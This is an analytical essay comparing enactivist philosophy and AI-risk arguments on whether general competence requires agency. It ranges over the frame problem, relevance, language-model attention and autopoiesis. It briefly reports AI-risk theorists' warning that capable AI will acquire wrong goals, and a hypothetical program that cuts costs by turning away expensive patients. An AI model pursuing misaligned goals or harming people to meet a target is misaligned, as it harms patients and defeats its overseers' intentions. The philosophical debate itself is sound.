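# Does general competence require agency? The enactivist argument and the AI-risk argument compared

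## What does it mean to say that general competence requires agency?

Philosophers, biologists and AI researchers have long disagreed about whether a machine could be generally competent without having goals. General competence is the ability to do well at an open-ended range of tasks, including ones that nobody defined in advance. Agency, in its most basic sense, is acting in pursuit of goals. Narrow competence doesn't require agency, since a calculator multiplies perfectly and nobody thinks it has goals. But two groups of writers who agree on almost nothing else about AI hold that a generally competent system would have to be an agent.

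One group draws on phenomenology, the philosophical study of how the world appears in experience. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and early critic of AI research, took from Martin Heidegger the idea that people find their way around because things matter to them. Enactivism, the view that cognition is the activity by which a self-maintaining being makes sense of its world, grounds that idea in biology. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) traces the approach to the Chilean neuroscientist Francisco Varela, whose simplest example was a living cell. The cell makes its own parts and membrane, and things in its surroundings are good or harmful for it depending on how they affect that work. Enactivists want to explain what minds are and how they grow out of life. Many of them discuss AI mainly as a contrast, though a few hope to build artificial agents modeled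 on living things.

The other group is AI-risk theorists, who ask what a very capable AI would do and whether people could still control it. The best known are Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues for the claim in its title.

Enactivists and AI-risk theorists have little sympathy for each other's views, so it is odd that they share a premise. The biologist and philosopher Johannes Jaeger, the enactivist side's most outspoken writer on AI, calls superintelligence "an unrealistic myth" in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry* (2023). On LessWrong, a forum where AI-risk theorists publish much of their work, a commenter in the thread *Thoughts on paper How Organisms Come to Know the World* described a technical phrase from a paper Jaeger co-wrote as an obscure way of saying "memory".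 The commenter also advised readers to assume that contested claims from the paper's publisher are wrong. One comment can't represent a whole field, but it illustrates the tone of the disagreement.

### One premise, two opposite conclusions

The premise is a conditional: if a system is generally competent, then it is an agent with goals.

Jaeger writes "without agency no true general intelligence" and argues that algorithms have no agency, so he concludes that they will not reach general intelligence. In his view, an algorithm's goals always come from a programmer, a designer or a data scientist, even when training on huge datasets makes this hard to see. His conclusion applies only to algorithms, and he predicts that if anyone ever creates a general intelligence, it will come out of a biological laboratory.

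Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman (2022) had already reached the same conclusion in *How Organisms Come to Know the World*, arguing from affordances, the opportunities for action that surroundings offer. Nobody can list in advance every use that someone might find for a thing, so, they argue, no algorithm can cover them all, and only organisms can exploit new ones. In *Agency and the Cyborg Myth* (2026), an episode of the podcast Brain Inspired, Jaeger again distinguishes organisms from AI by their ability to judge which problems are relevant.

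Yudkowsky and Soares argue from competence to agency. In *Learning to Want*, an online supplement to their book, they write that building AIs able to do sufficiently impressive things "will tend to cause" those AIs to want things. They also think such AIs are on the way. In a second supplement, *How could a machine end up with its own priorities?*, they expect AI companies to keep making their systems better at solving big problems, and expect the systems to become more driven as a result.

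| | Jaeger | Yudkowsky and Soares |
|---|---|---|
| Shared premise | A generally competent system is an agent with goals | A generally competent system is an agent with goals |
| Added premise | Algorithms are not agents | Companies are on course to build generally competent AI |
| Conclusion | Algorithms will not become generally competent | That AI will be an agent with goals |

Both inferences are valid. Jaeger's is *modus tollens* (if P then Q; not Q; so not P), and Yudkowsky and Soares's is *modus ponens* (if P then Q; P; so Q). They lead to very different practical advice. Jaeger wants people to stop worrying about runaway machines and attend to the harm that narrow AI does to human behaviour. Yudkowsky and Soares warn that the goals generally competent systems acquire are liable to be wrong.

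### How strong is "requires"?

The conditional comes in three strengths, and writers on both sides slide between them.

In its strongest form, the claim is that general competence logically requires agency, so a generally competent system without goals is a contradiction in terms. Jaeger argues for this partly by definition, listing seven things that general intelligence must include: reasoning, problem solving, learning, common-sense knowledge, defining and adjusting one's own goals, dealing with ambiguous and ill-defined situations, and creating new representations of what one knows. Because the fifth item is already a form of agency, it follows from the definition that general intelligence requires agency.

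Jaeger's definition makes agency a requirement for general intelligence without showing that competence depends on it. A machine that cured diseases and ran hospitals, entirely on goals that other people had given it, would not count as generally intelligent under this definition, however well it treated patients. General competence is therefore better defined by performance alone, which leaves open whether it requires agency.

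Jaeger also makes an argument about performance. *Naturalizing relevance realization* (Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues, 2024) holds that a being that wants nothing cannot tell what is relevant to it, and so cannot deal with problems that nobody has defined for it. If this is right, the machine in the last paragraph could not exist, whatever we called it. Soares also connects competence to wanting, but for a different reason. He has described the link as almost a tautology, because hitting a distant target in a surprising world means continually re-aiming at it.

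On a weaker reading, general competence requires agency in practice but not in principle. A machine could conceivably be competent without pursuing anything if it looked up its answers in a table listing the right response to every situation it could ever meet, but nobody could write such an enormous table. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), an overview of dangers from AI, makes a claim of about this strength. It says that tools evolve toward agency because complex real-world tasks "fundamentally require autonomous optimization under uncertainty".

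The weakest version says only that agency is likely to accompany competence. The phrase "will tend to cause" expresses a claim of this kind. Chai and Railton, a computer scientist and a philosopher at the University of Michigan who belong to neither camp, also take this kind of position. In *Agency in Humans and AI* (2025), they call agency "a core element" of how AI systems can become more intelligent, because acting is a way of learning. A system that acts can compare what happened with what it expected and correct its picture of the world. On this account, agency is a very good way to gain intelligence, but possibly not the only one.

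The AI-risk argument needs a weaker link between competence and agency than the enactivist argument does. Yudkowsky and Soares need only a tendency. If nine in ten generally competent systems would pursue goals, their warning would be almost as strong. Jaeger wants to show that algorithms will never be generally competent, so he needs a requirement without exceptions, or at least one that holds for every algorithm anybody could build. If competent systems were usually but not always agents, a competent algorithm could be one of the exceptions, even if algorithms are never agents.

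### Two meanings of "agent"

All this assumes that the word "agent" means the same thing in both columns of the table. It doesn't.

Soares says that a system wants an outcome "in the behaviorist sense" if it brings that outcome about from many different starting points and despite many obstacles, whatever goes on inside it. He illustrates this with a blender, an example he credits to Yudkowsky. Nobody would say that an ordinary blender wants to blend apples. But if a blender spat out the oranges someone had put in it, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself into the wall, people would start to talk as though it had a goal, and they could do so without knowing how it worked. *The AI Risk Spectrum* borrows the definition and applies it to a chess program, which counts as an agent because it heads for checkmate however its opponent plays.

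Wanting of this kind comes in degrees, and even very simple things can have a little of it. *The Road to Wanting*, also a supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, begins with a rock, which rolls downhill but does not steer around ravines, and so wants nothing. A thermostat that holds a house between 70 and 74°F steers a little, but if its thermometer sticks at 67°F, it will run the heater forever. Next comes a digger wasp that leaves a dead cricket at the mouth of her burrow while she checks inside. The entomologist Jean-Henri Fabre moved the cricket a few inches away each time, and reported that one wasp restarted her routine forty times. A wasp from another colony caught on after two or three rounds and dragged the cricket straight in. The last example is a beaver, which mends a leak with whatever comes to hand. At each step, the animal can get past a wider range of obstacles.

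Some readers take all this figuratively. *Computers Don't Want* (2025), a Computational Complexity blog post responding to the book, presents the third chapter as a subtle argument about machines that have no desires of their own. Yudkowsky and Soares would not much mind this reading, since they do not claim that an AI will have human-like feelings. They worry about where its behaviour leads.

Enactivists instead require a system to have concerns of its own, meaning that some things matter to it because of what it is, and not only because someone assigned them. *The Problem of Meaning* (Kiverstein, Kirchhoff and Froese, 2022) describes the aim of building artificial agents "that are the source of their own values, needs and goals", each with its own perspective on the world. Jaeger and colleagues define natural agency as a living system's capability to start actions "according to its own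 internal norms". A bacterium swimming toward nutrients has natural agency. Nobody gave it the task of eating, and enactivists think its goals come from its need to keep rebuilding itself to avoid falling apart. A self-driving car lacks it, since the passenger chooses the destination and the engineers decided what counts as driving well.

Having concerns of one's own doesn't require consciousness either. Jaeger says that natural agency takes no cognition or intention, and a bacterium has neither. Behaviourist wanting depends on how reliably a system reaches an outcome, while having its own concerns depends on where the goal came from. The thermostat has a trace of behaviourist wanting but no concerns of its own. Jaeger grants that algorithms can have purposes and even some autonomy in choosing among tasks, so when he writes that they have no agency, he means that they have no concerns of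 their own. Yudkowsky and Soares are predicting reliable steering when they write that AIs will come to want things, so Jaeger's added premise and their conclusion could both be true.

*Generative models of living development*, a paper on artificial life, draws a similar line between "agentic functionality", meaning the autonomous coordination of sensing and action around goals, and genuine agency, which behaviour alone cannot establish. Chai and Railton instead treat agency as a matter of degree. They list seven capacities (representation, goal-directedness, expectation, decision-making, planning, learning and autonomy) and let each vary by degrees, so a sponge larva and a robot vacuum cleaner both count as modest agents. On their scale, the fact that humans still set most of the goals of current AI systems is one limitation among several, whereas an enactivist would consider it decisive.

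### A ward where infections have doubled

An invented example helps keep the two senses apart. A hospital asks an AI to find out why infections on one of its wards have doubled. The request leaves open both the cause and how to investigate it. The hospital may have hired a new cleaning firm. A sink drain may be harbouring bacteria. Another ward may have closed and sent over its sickest patients. Or the laboratory may have switched to a more sensitive test, in which case infections have not doubled. The hospital doesn't tell the AI which records are relevant, and the decisive fact may be something a night nurse noticed but never wrote down.

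Yudkowsky and Soares discuss a more ambitious version of such a task in the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* supplements. They ask whether an AI could cure Alzheimer's disease without having to persist at roadblocks, work out what it needs to know, run its own experiments and revise its plans. They answer "Possibly", since the cure might turn out to be a simple drug. They are more doubtful about cancer, and think curing ageing would surely take a dogged, goal-oriented system.

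The ward problem also has easy and hard versions. If the new laboratory test is to blame, the AI can find that out by searching the records, and it hardly needs to want anything. But if the first three explanations fail, the swabs go missing and the ward manager stops answering messages, the AI must keep trying new ways to answer the same question. On this view, it then needs to want an explanation of the infections, in the behaviourist sense, but it doesn't need to care about the patients.

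Jaeger sees an earlier difficulty, in working out what is relevant to the problem. An algorithm can work on a problem once somebody has specified a starting state, a target state and a finite space of steps between them, and he accepts that it may then far outperform people. On the ward, someone first has to see that the smell from a drain might matter and the colour of the new curtains probably doesn't. By his argument, the staff can do this because infections matter to them, while the AI would be sorting through what they had thought to record.

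To do the whole job itself, the AI would need concerns of its own. The enactivist Ezequiel Di Paolo told Quanta Magazine that this would involve a body whose parts depend on one another and on the world outside, with nothing guaranteed, "so there's investment in getting things right". He imagines such a robot starting to overheat at its work and asking whether the task could wait until tomorrow.

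Both camps therefore expect an AI without agency to fail on the hard version of the ward problem, but in different ways. The AI-risk theorists expect it to stop or drift off task when something blocks its way. The enactivists think it could work without pause and still fail to identify which facts are relevant to the infections.

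## Why would knowing what is relevant require caring?

The enactivist claim about relevance grew out of a problem in logic. In 1969 the computer scientists John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes wanted to describe actions in formal logic so that a machine could work out their results. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* illustrates the difficulty with two rules. Painting an object gives it the new colour, and moving an object gives it the new position. Suppose someone paints a red object blue and then carries it from the house to the garden. Anyone can see that the object in the garden is now blue, but the rules prove only that it is in the garden, because they don't rule out that moving it changed its colour.

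Logicians can add further rules, known as frame axioms, that state what each action leaves unchanged. For example, moving an object does not change its colour. But most actions leave most things unchanged, so a world with M possible actions and N properties needs nearly M × N frame axioms. With 100 actions and 1,000 properties, that means close to 100,000 axioms. A single default rule would be better, under which things stay as they are unless there is evidence of a change. Classical logic does not allow such a default, because adding a premise to a classical argument never removes a conclusion, and a conclusion drawn by default must be withdrawn if there is an exception, such as someone dropping the object into a pot of paint while moving it. Researchers eventually built logics that allow for exceptions, and this narrow frame problem is now more or less solved.

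### Dennett's robots

Philosophers took over the name for a broader problem, which Daniel Dennett's essay *Cognitive Wheels* (1984) made famous with a story about three robots. Each robot needs its spare battery, which is on a wagon in a room with a time bomb. R1 pulls the wagon out of the room, but the bomb is on the wagon too. Its designers then build R1D1, which deduces the consequences of an action before acting. It has just finished proving that moving the wagon won't change the colour of the walls when the bomb goes off. So they build R2D1, which identifies irrelevant consequences and ignores them. R2D1 is still outside the room, ignoring thousands of consequences, when the bomb goes off.

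R2D1 has a test for relevance, but it has to apply the test to every consequence, so it still checks everything. The relevance problem is how a system can pick out what bears on its situation without checking everything. Lormand (1998), in *Frame Problem*, complains that the philosophers' versions are "merely superficially related" to the original puzzle. That seems right, so the logicians' success does not settle the relevance problem, and their long struggle is no evidence that it is insoluble.

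Faster computers would not be enough to save R2D1. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, a search engine can find every web page that mentions both bananas and mandolins in a fraction of a second, but somebody first has to realise that bananas and mandolins are relevant to the question. The philosopher Jerry Fodor thought that anything could be relevant to anything else, and called the frame problem "Hamlet's problem: when to stop thinking".

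In a 2006 interview with Pagondiotis, *Intelligence and the ability to take responsibility*, the philosopher John Haugeland gave a more everyday example. Suppose a program has to translate the sentence "The box was in the pen." A human translator knows that boxes don't fit inside fountain pens, and so picks the word for a playpen. The program may have the sizes of boxes and pens stored among thousands of other facts about them, but it still has to determine that size is relevant here. If the previous sentence was "They never found the microfilm", the box may be tiny and the pen may be a fountain pen.

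### The regress

The AI researcher Marvin Minsky proposed storing knowledge in packages called frames. A frame for a birthday party would list the facts that normally matter at one, such as presents and cake. But the program must recognise that it is at a birthday party before it can use the frame. Candles are a clue, but churches have candles too, and the wallpaper is irrelevant. To know which clues count, the program needs another frame for recognising situations, and then some way of telling when to use that one. Dreyfus calls this a regress of "frames for recognizing relevant frames for recognizing relevant facts" in *Why Heideggerian AI Failed* (2007).

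Jaeger and colleagues find the same regress in more modern methods. A rule of thumb can make an enormous search manageable, but only if it suits the situation, and judging whether it does already requires a sense of which features of the situation matter. If the program instead treats the choice of where to search as another optimisation problem, that problem needs its own search space, and so on.

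The computer scientist Drew McDermott replied that people also overlook things, so a program could stop the regress with a rough cut-off and be no worse than they are. Fodor answered that this doesn't explain where to put the cut-off, which was the original question. Both have a point. People do stop somewhere, usually in a sensible place, and they can't be doing it by consulting a rule about which rule to consult. At some level, then, a competent system must respond to what is relevant without applying a rule for relevance. The regress doesn't show how a system does this, and it doesn't prove that computers can't. Haugeland thought that rule-based AI was misguided because a generation of work on the problem had gone so badly, but he told Pagondiotis that he did not know of any argument that the problem was unsolvable in principle.

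### Things that already matter

Heidegger would have objected to the way Minsky set up the problem, which was to start with neutral facts and ask how to pick out the ones that matter. Heidegger thought that people never start with neutral facts. Adding "is for hammering" to a list of facts about a hammer just adds one more fact, and leaves out the nails, the house somebody is building and the carpenter's physical skill. In a 1925 lecture course, he said that people first meet a "for writing", a "for going in and out" and a "for illuminating", rather than a desk, a door and a lamp.

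Dreyfus uses a classroom to explain how this removes the need for a search. A teacher ignores most of what is in the room, including the chalk dust in the corners and the marks on the desks, but attends to the marks on the blackboard. If the room gets too warm, she feels drawn to open the windows. The dust never occurs to her, whereas R2D1 would consider it and then dismiss it. Years in classrooms have changed how classrooms look to her, and each lesson changes that a little more.

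What draws her depends on what she is trying to do. Her books and desk would mean something else to a burglar. *Giving a Damn*, a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of essays on Haugeland, says that a philosopher's desk and computer show up as meaningful in light of a commitment to being a philosopher. Heidegger calls the underlying condition care (*Sorge*), by which he does not mean a warm feeling. Lemelin (2025), in *Haugeland's understanding*, explains care as a structure with three sides: a person has a past she did not choose, is absorbed in what she is doing now, and is always heading toward something she might become. A bored teacher who would rather be at home still cares in this sense.

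The whole argument then runs as follows.

1. A system that copes with open-ended situations must single out what is relevant without checking everything.
2. Rules alone cannot do this, because choosing the right rule takes another rule.
3. So the system must, at bottom, respond directly to things that already stand out as mattering.
4. Things stand out as mattering only to a being that cares.
5. So a system that copes with open-ended situations must care.

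The regress supports the argument up to and including the claim that we respond directly to what is relevant. The further claim that only a caring being can respond this way needs separate support, as Dreyfus's favourite piece of neuroscience shows.

The neuroscientist Walter Freeman recorded activity in the part of a rabbit's brain that handles smell. In his model, a hungry rabbit sniffs around until it finds food, and its neural connections then strengthen according to how well the food satisfied its need. The next time it meets a similar smell, activity across the whole region settles into a stable pattern, much as a ball rolls to the bottom of a bowl. The pattern reflects what the smell means to the rabbit (something to eat) more than its chemistry. The rabbit has no store of separate facts to search through; when it learns a new smell, all its existing patterns shift slightly.

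In the rabbit, a network shaped by experience stops the regress because it reacts without looking anything up, and hunger determines which reactions get stronger. Such a network could perhaps still stop the regress if something other than hunger strengthened its reactions. Dreyfus thinks Freeman's model needs help from temporal-difference reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to predict its reward and changes course when the prediction drops. Engineers use the same technique on machines, and they choose the reward.

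Dreyfus did not think this would be enough. He concluded that the programmers would also have to include a model of a body much like a human one, with its needs, pleasures, pains and cultural background, and he thought they had no chance of doing it. His reason was that a machine could not learn to act intelligently in the human world unless things were significant for it in the way they are for people. This is a good reason to want the machine's sense of relevance to match the human one, but it doesn't show that the machine must have needs in order to achieve that match.

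Dreyfus's account of unfamiliar cases also has a gap. Someone betting on a horse race usually looks at the horse's age, record and jockey, but sometimes the deciding fact is that the horse is allergic to goldenrod, or that the jockey has just had a fight with the owner. Dreyfus suggests that situations which mattered in the past stay at the edge of our attention and draw it when they might matter again. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that he does not explain how people then figure out what is relevant. A bettor may care a great deal about winning but have no past experience with allergic horses to draw on.

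### "Computers don't give a damn"

The argument's best-known slogan comes from Haugeland's 1979 essay on language: "the trouble with artificial intelligence is that computers don't give a damn." He thought that readers draw on several kinds of context. One is common sense. In "I left my raincoat in the bathtub, because it was still wet", grammar alone cannot settle whether the coat or the bathtub was wet. Another is the situation, as in a detective story, where the meaning of a remark depends on who turns out to have committed the crime. A third lies in the reader, and *The Prospects for AI*, a set of lecture notes from Lancaster University, explains it through guilt, shame and embarrassment. Haugeland described an embarrassing incident and argued that nobody could translate the story properly into German without grasping what was embarrassing about it. He thought the translator needs a self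 that can suffer embarrassment to grasp this.

Lemelin defends the slogan but grants that large language models now handle common sense and situations. ChatGPT answers that the raincoat was wet and can explain why. Researchers who ran the leading test of this ability, the Winograd Schema Challenge, have conceded that language models have beaten it. Lemelin still holds that the models do not understand what they write, because they do not care about anything.

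Perhaps machines do not really understand stories. But in 1979, their lack of caring was supposed to explain why they could not follow a story. If a machine follows a story without caring, then caring is a condition for understanding in some richer sense, and general competence, which is a matter of performance, does not require it.

Haugeland's later work is more useful on performance. He told Pagondiotis that someone who didn't give a damn about conflicts between theory and observation could not be a scientist. Giving a damn usually means working to resolve the conflict, but sometimes it means facing the possibility that the whole theory must be abandoned.

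Brian Cantwell Smith, a philosopher and computer scientist, developed this thought in *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019). He calls what computers do "reckoning", which means calculating with representations, often far better than people can. He says "judgment" requires people to be committed to the world that the representations are about, and willing to give up even their categories when those don't fit it. On the hospital ward from the previous section, a reckoner would accept the doubled infection count and look for its cause. Someone with judgment would also ask whether the laboratory still defines "infection" as it did last year.

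A checklist could cover that question, and good epidemiologists have one. Cantwell Smith would presumably reply that no checklist covers every way records can fail to match the world, and he would be right. But this is the regress argument again, which shows that judgment cannot consist of rules. A habit of doubting one's records might still be learned like any other habit.

### Relevance realisation

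In 2012, the cognitive scientist John Vervaeke and his colleagues named this ability "relevance realisation". It is the process by which a limited being picks out what matters from far more than it could take in. According to the Psychology of Technology Institute's *Our Frame Problem*, Vervaeke thinks it may be the essence of cognition, from simple movements to wisdom.

Vervaeke compares relevance to evolutionary fitness. Just as no trait makes an animal fit in every environment, no feature is relevant in every situation, so looking for what all relevant things have in common is hopeless. Biologists explain fitness by describing a process, natural selection, and Vervaeke tries to do the same for relevance. In his account, opposed strategies compete for a being's limited resources, and the balance between them shifts as results come in. Someone who has lost her keys may search one coat thoroughly,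 give up and glance around the whole flat, then go back to the coat because it has a hole in the lining. She is trading focus against breadth without a formula for when to switch.

A computer could do everything described so far. Jaeger and colleagues, including Vervaeke, consider this a flaw in the original theory. They say it still treats relevance realisation as a kind of algorithm and takes the being's goals for granted. Their 2024 paper tries to fix both faults, and the two fixes are easy to confuse.

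One familiar argument is that a being that wants nothing cannot tell what is relevant to it. Enactivists say that algorithms "never even encounter" the problem of relevance, rather than trying to solve it and failing.

Jaeger and colleagues also argue that no algorithm could fully capture relevance realisation. In a large world, where nobody can list the possible states and problems in advance, the features that might matter do not form a definite set. They share no property from which one could derive the rest, and trying to find them by optimisation starts the regress. Jaeger and colleagues conclude that relevance realisation cannot be completely formalised and that organisms, since they manage it, are not completely computable either. They compare this to Gödel's proof that any sufficiently rich formal system of mathematics leaves some truths unproved, and find further support in the theoretical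 biologist Robert Rosen's conjecture that every algorithmic model of a living thing must leave something out.

The comparison with Gödel is weaker than it seems. Gödel proved a theorem about formal systems. Jaeger and colleagues ask whether it is really surprising that the world can't be formalised if mathematics can't, which is a fair question but not a proof. And a program can deal with cases that nobody listed, as a pocket calculator does when it adds numbers that no one has added before. Relevance is much messier than addition, but the lack of a list does not by itself prevent a program from working out what is relevant.

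They also grant that algorithms can imitate relevance realisation, and claim only that the imitation will always leave something out. Whether this limits a machine's competence depends on how much is left out. If it is only a little, a machine could run the hospital and still be incomplete in their sense.

The argument that relevance is not computable has little to do with caring, because if it is right, giving an algorithm goals of its own would not help. Only the argument that machines fail because they have no goals of their own connects competence to agency. If that argument is right, a machine with its own goals might succeed, whether or not it runs an algorithm.

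### Whose concern does it have to be?

That argument starts from a true premise, that what is relevant depends on purpose. Suppose a robot takes a teacup out of a cupboard. If the job is to make tea, it matters that the cup is now within reach of the teapot, but if the job is to clean the cupboard, it matters that the shelf underneath is now bare. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses this example to show that relevance depends on context. Here the context is what somebody wants done, and without any purpose, nothing about the cup would be relevant.

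This doesn't show that the robot itself must want tea. Jaeger and colleagues phrase their claim in terms of what is relevant "for you", which makes it nearly true by definition, because nothing is relevant *for* a being to which nothing matters. But the hospital wants to know what is relevant to the infections, and that depends on the hospital's concerns.

An airport sniffer dog picks out explosives from thousands of suitcases, but explosives mean nothing to it, and it works for a ball or a biscuit. So a system can track what is relevant to a concern it does not share. An enactivist can fairly point out that the dog does want its biscuit, and that it would never have learned the smell without some concern of its own. The example therefore leaves open whether a system needs any concern at all.

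Machine learning gives a reason to doubt that last possibility. What people care about affects what they write, what they leave out and which answers they praise. A network that learns to predict these choices may acquire the human sense of relevance without having any of the needs behind it.

Today's language models do much of this with a mechanism called attention. The model gives each word (strictly, each fragment of text) one list of numbers that works as a query and another that works as a label. To decide how much word *j* should count for word *i*, it multiplies the query of *i* by the label of *j*, entry by entry, and adds up the products to get a score, *s*. After scaling, the weight is exp(*s*) divided by the sum of the same quantity for all the words in view, so the weights add up to one. The model then passes information between words in proportion to these weights. In the raincoat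 sentence, "it" could take most of its information from "raincoat". The model compares "it" with every word before it in a single pass that takes little computation, without using a rule about which rule to apply. Training has already set the numbers that produce the queries and labels.

In *The Metaphysics We Train*, a Heideggerian reading of machine learning, Shakeri (2026) accepts that attention can pick out relevant features without a regress. Shakeri objects that the model calculates relevance by multiplying numbers and does not care about it. Shakeri therefore argues that Heideggerians should stop asking whether the machine can perform the task and instead ask, "What is the machine doing when it performs the task?"

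That is a reasonable question for a philosopher, but asking it means giving up the link between caring and competence. The same thing happens when Shakeri discusses emotion. The AI researcher Ilya Sutskever has pointed to patients with damage to the front of the brain who deliberate endlessly because nothing matters to them. They are probably the best evidence that people need to care in order to think well. Shakeri replies that in reinforcement learning, a learned number can cut the search short as emotion does, without the mortality and the stakes that lie behind emotion in people. But if the number does that, the machine has what the patients lack, at least for making choices.

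Shakeri does make one claim about performance, that a system without care cannot notice when a problem should never have been treated as optimisation. Shakeri imagines a program that has to cut the cost of medical care and does so by turning away the most expensive patients. A person could feel that something was wrong and stop, though Shakeri admits that people and institutions often don't. But people have written a great deal about why turning away the sick is wrong, and a model could learn to object from what they wrote. Shakeri would have to claim that a model could not object in a case unlike any that people had written about, and gives no separate argument for that.

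Jaeger and colleagues can still object that the machine's standards come from outside. That is true, but by their own account, a bacterium also inherited the standard that sugar is good and poison is bad, from countless generations of trial and error. Both the bacterium and the machine got their standards from a process that ended before they faced the case at hand, so inheriting standards cannot distinguish them.

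Enactivists have a better reply, which Dreyfus comes close to making. Standards of relevance go out of date, and a being with something at stake finds out when they do because it suffers the consequences. The rabbit that follows the wrong smell stays hungry, and its brain changes. Suppose the infections on the ward come from a new kind of catheter, which nobody has written about. An AI with a borrowed sense of relevance might never consider the catheter, while the nurses, who keep losing patients, would go on looking until they found the cause.

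The AI could keep looking too, if it checked whether infections fell after each attempt and changed its view of what was relevant when they didn't. It would then be pursuing an outcome through repeated failure, which is wanting in the behaviourist sense, even if the hospital had assigned the outcome. So knowing what is relevant does require agency, because it requires correction, but only the kind of agency that AI-risk theorists talk about. To show that it also requires the system to have concerns of its own, enactivists have to explain why an assigned goal could not correct the system's view of what is relevant as hunger corrects a rabbit's, and their explanation begins with the fact that a hungry rabbit can die.

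## Why would caring require a life that can fail?

The philosopher Hans Jonas asked how a hungry animal differs from a torpedo that steers itself toward a ship. Both sense a target and correct their course when they drift off it, and the founders of cybernetics, the science of feedback and control, had treated such correction as the basis of purposeful behaviour. Jonas thought this account left out something between sensing and moving, which he called a centre of concern. *Enactive artificial intelligence* (Froese and Ziemke, 2009) takes up his reason, which is that a torpedo exists whether it is running or lying in a rack, but an organism has to keep going because "to be going is its very existence".

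Jonas traced the difference to metabolism. A stone persists by keeping the same matter, whereas an organism must keep replacing its matter and dies when the exchange stops. He suggested that mortality might be "the narrow door through which value" entered an indifferent universe. Weber and Varela (2002) conclude in *Life after Kant* that an organism is always in need, because it depends on materials it doesn't yet have. This need gives it a point of view from which some things are good and others bad. Enactivists call the underlying condition precariousness, meaning that the system will fall apart unless it keeps acting to maintain itself.

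Jonas argued partly from introspection. Kant had held that nobody can make sense of even a blade of grass without thinking of it as having purposes, but he left open whether it really has them. Jonas answered that people are organisms too, and that because they know from their own experience what it is to strive to stay alive, they can recognise the same striving in a bacterium that swims away from a poison. Mario Villalobos and Dave Ward have criticised this inference as anthropomorphism, and they have a point, since a person's wish to stay alive is poor evidence about bacteria. Enactivists needed a description of organisms that didn't depend on anyone's inner experience.

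### A cell that makes itself

In the early 1970s, Varela and his fellow Chilean biologist Humberto Maturana developed the concept of autopoiesis, from the Greek for self-making. An autopoietic system is a network of processes that produce components, which continually regenerate the network and mark it off as a distinct unit. In a cell, metabolism produces the molecules of the membrane, and the membrane holds in the chemicals that metabolism needs, so if either fails, the other soon fails too.

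A candle flame also keeps its shape while matter and energy stream through it, but nobody thinks it is alive. Jaeger explains the difference between a flame and a living thing through constraints, the structures that channel a physical process in one direction rather than another. A flame doesn't make the wick that constrains it. In a cell, each constraint depends on others in the same system and helps produce others. Enzymes, for example, speed up the reactions that build more enzymes.

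This description doesn't mention purpose, and Maturana and Varela at first denied that living systems had any. Weber and Varela instead ascribe two purposes to every organism: to maintain itself and, as a result, to make sense of its surroundings by evaluating how they bear on its survival. Barrett asks what had changed, and whether enactivists have brought back genuine purpose or "just a more sophisticated way of explaining its semblance". The definition of autopoiesis had stayed essentially the same, so the purpose comes from a reasonable interpretation of the biology, and a biologist could accept every fact about cells without adopting it.

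### How a bacterium can do better or worse

Weber and Varela's example is a bacterium swimming toward sucrose. The sucrose is food only because the bacterium's metabolism uses it to keep the bacterium alive.

In a 2005 paper, Ezequiel Di Paolo pointed out a gap in this account. Self-production alone supplies only one norm, which a system either meets or doesn't. Suppose a bacterium dies when its energy reserve drops below 10 units. It is just as alive at 11 units as at 90. Nothing in the definition of autopoiesis makes 11 worse than 90, or implies that the bacterium will respond to the decline before it is too late. Yet organisms can be hungry, tired or sick, which are all ways of doing badly while still alive.

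Di Paolo therefore added adaptivity. An adaptive system can tell whether its state is moving toward or away from the limit of what it can survive, and it acts to reverse dangerous trends. An adaptive bacterium with 40 units and falling behaves differently from one with 40 units and rising. Di Paolo and Thompson (2012), in *Enactive Approach*, describe later ideas of this kind as extensions of the original theory, perhaps even departures from it.

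The gut bacterium *E. coli* shows how little machinery this kind of behaviour takes. It swims in a straight line for a second or so, then tumbles and sets off in a random new direction. While swimming, it compares the current sugar concentration with that of a few seconds ago. If the concentration is rising, it delays the next tumble. Runs toward the sugar therefore last longer than runs away from it, so the bacterium gradually drifts toward the sugar.

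On the enactivist account, sugar is good for the bacterium only because the bacterium will die without something like it. Swimming up the gradient is better than swimming down only because the bacterium regulates its movement in a way that keeps it further from death. Swimming the wrong way is then a mistake by the bacterium's own standard. A small robot that climbs toward a lamp could make the same movements, but its wrong turns would be mistakes only by the standard of whoever built it.

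The biology doesn't quite fit this account. In the 1960s the biochemist Julius Adler found that *E. coli* swims toward some chemicals it cannot use as food, and that mutants unable to digest a sugar still swim toward it. The receptors respond to the chemical whether or not it feeds the cell. (*E. coli* also has sensors that respond to its own energy supply, which fit Di Paolo's definition better.) An enactivist can say that Adler's bacteria were making a mistake, and that it counts as a mistake only because food matters to them. But the same receptors and tumbling rule would steer just as well in a device that couldn't starve.

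### Conditions for an agent

Di Paolo next defined agency without assuming that an agent must be alive. *Defining Agency* (Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, 2009) sets three conditions for being an agent.

An agent must have *individuality*, which means that it must draw the line between itself and its surroundings. A desk, a lamp and a computer make up a "workplace" only because somebody finds it useful to group them. Barandiaran and colleagues think that most robots depend on other people for their individuality in much the same way, since screws join the parts and a designer decides what the robot is for. If every individual needed an observer to pick it out, that observer would need another observer to pick it out, and so on without end.

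The next condition is *interactional asymmetry*, which means that an agent must be a source of activity and not merely undergo what happens to it. The agent has to modulate its exchange with its surroundings, but they can supply most of the energy. A gliding bird, for example, gets nearly all its motion from the wind and still flies where it wants with small movements of its wings.

Finally, agency requires *normativity*, meaning that the agent regulates what it does according to a norm. A tremor from Parkinson's disease, one of their puzzle cases, starts inside the patient, but the patient isn't regulating it to meet any norm.

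Putting these together, they define agency as an autonomous organisation that adaptively regulates its coupling with its environment and thereby helps to sustain itself. They add that such an organisation need not be a living organism. Tomczyk builds on this point in *I Act Therefore I Live?*, asking whether groups of people, or people combined with machines, could be autonomous agents.

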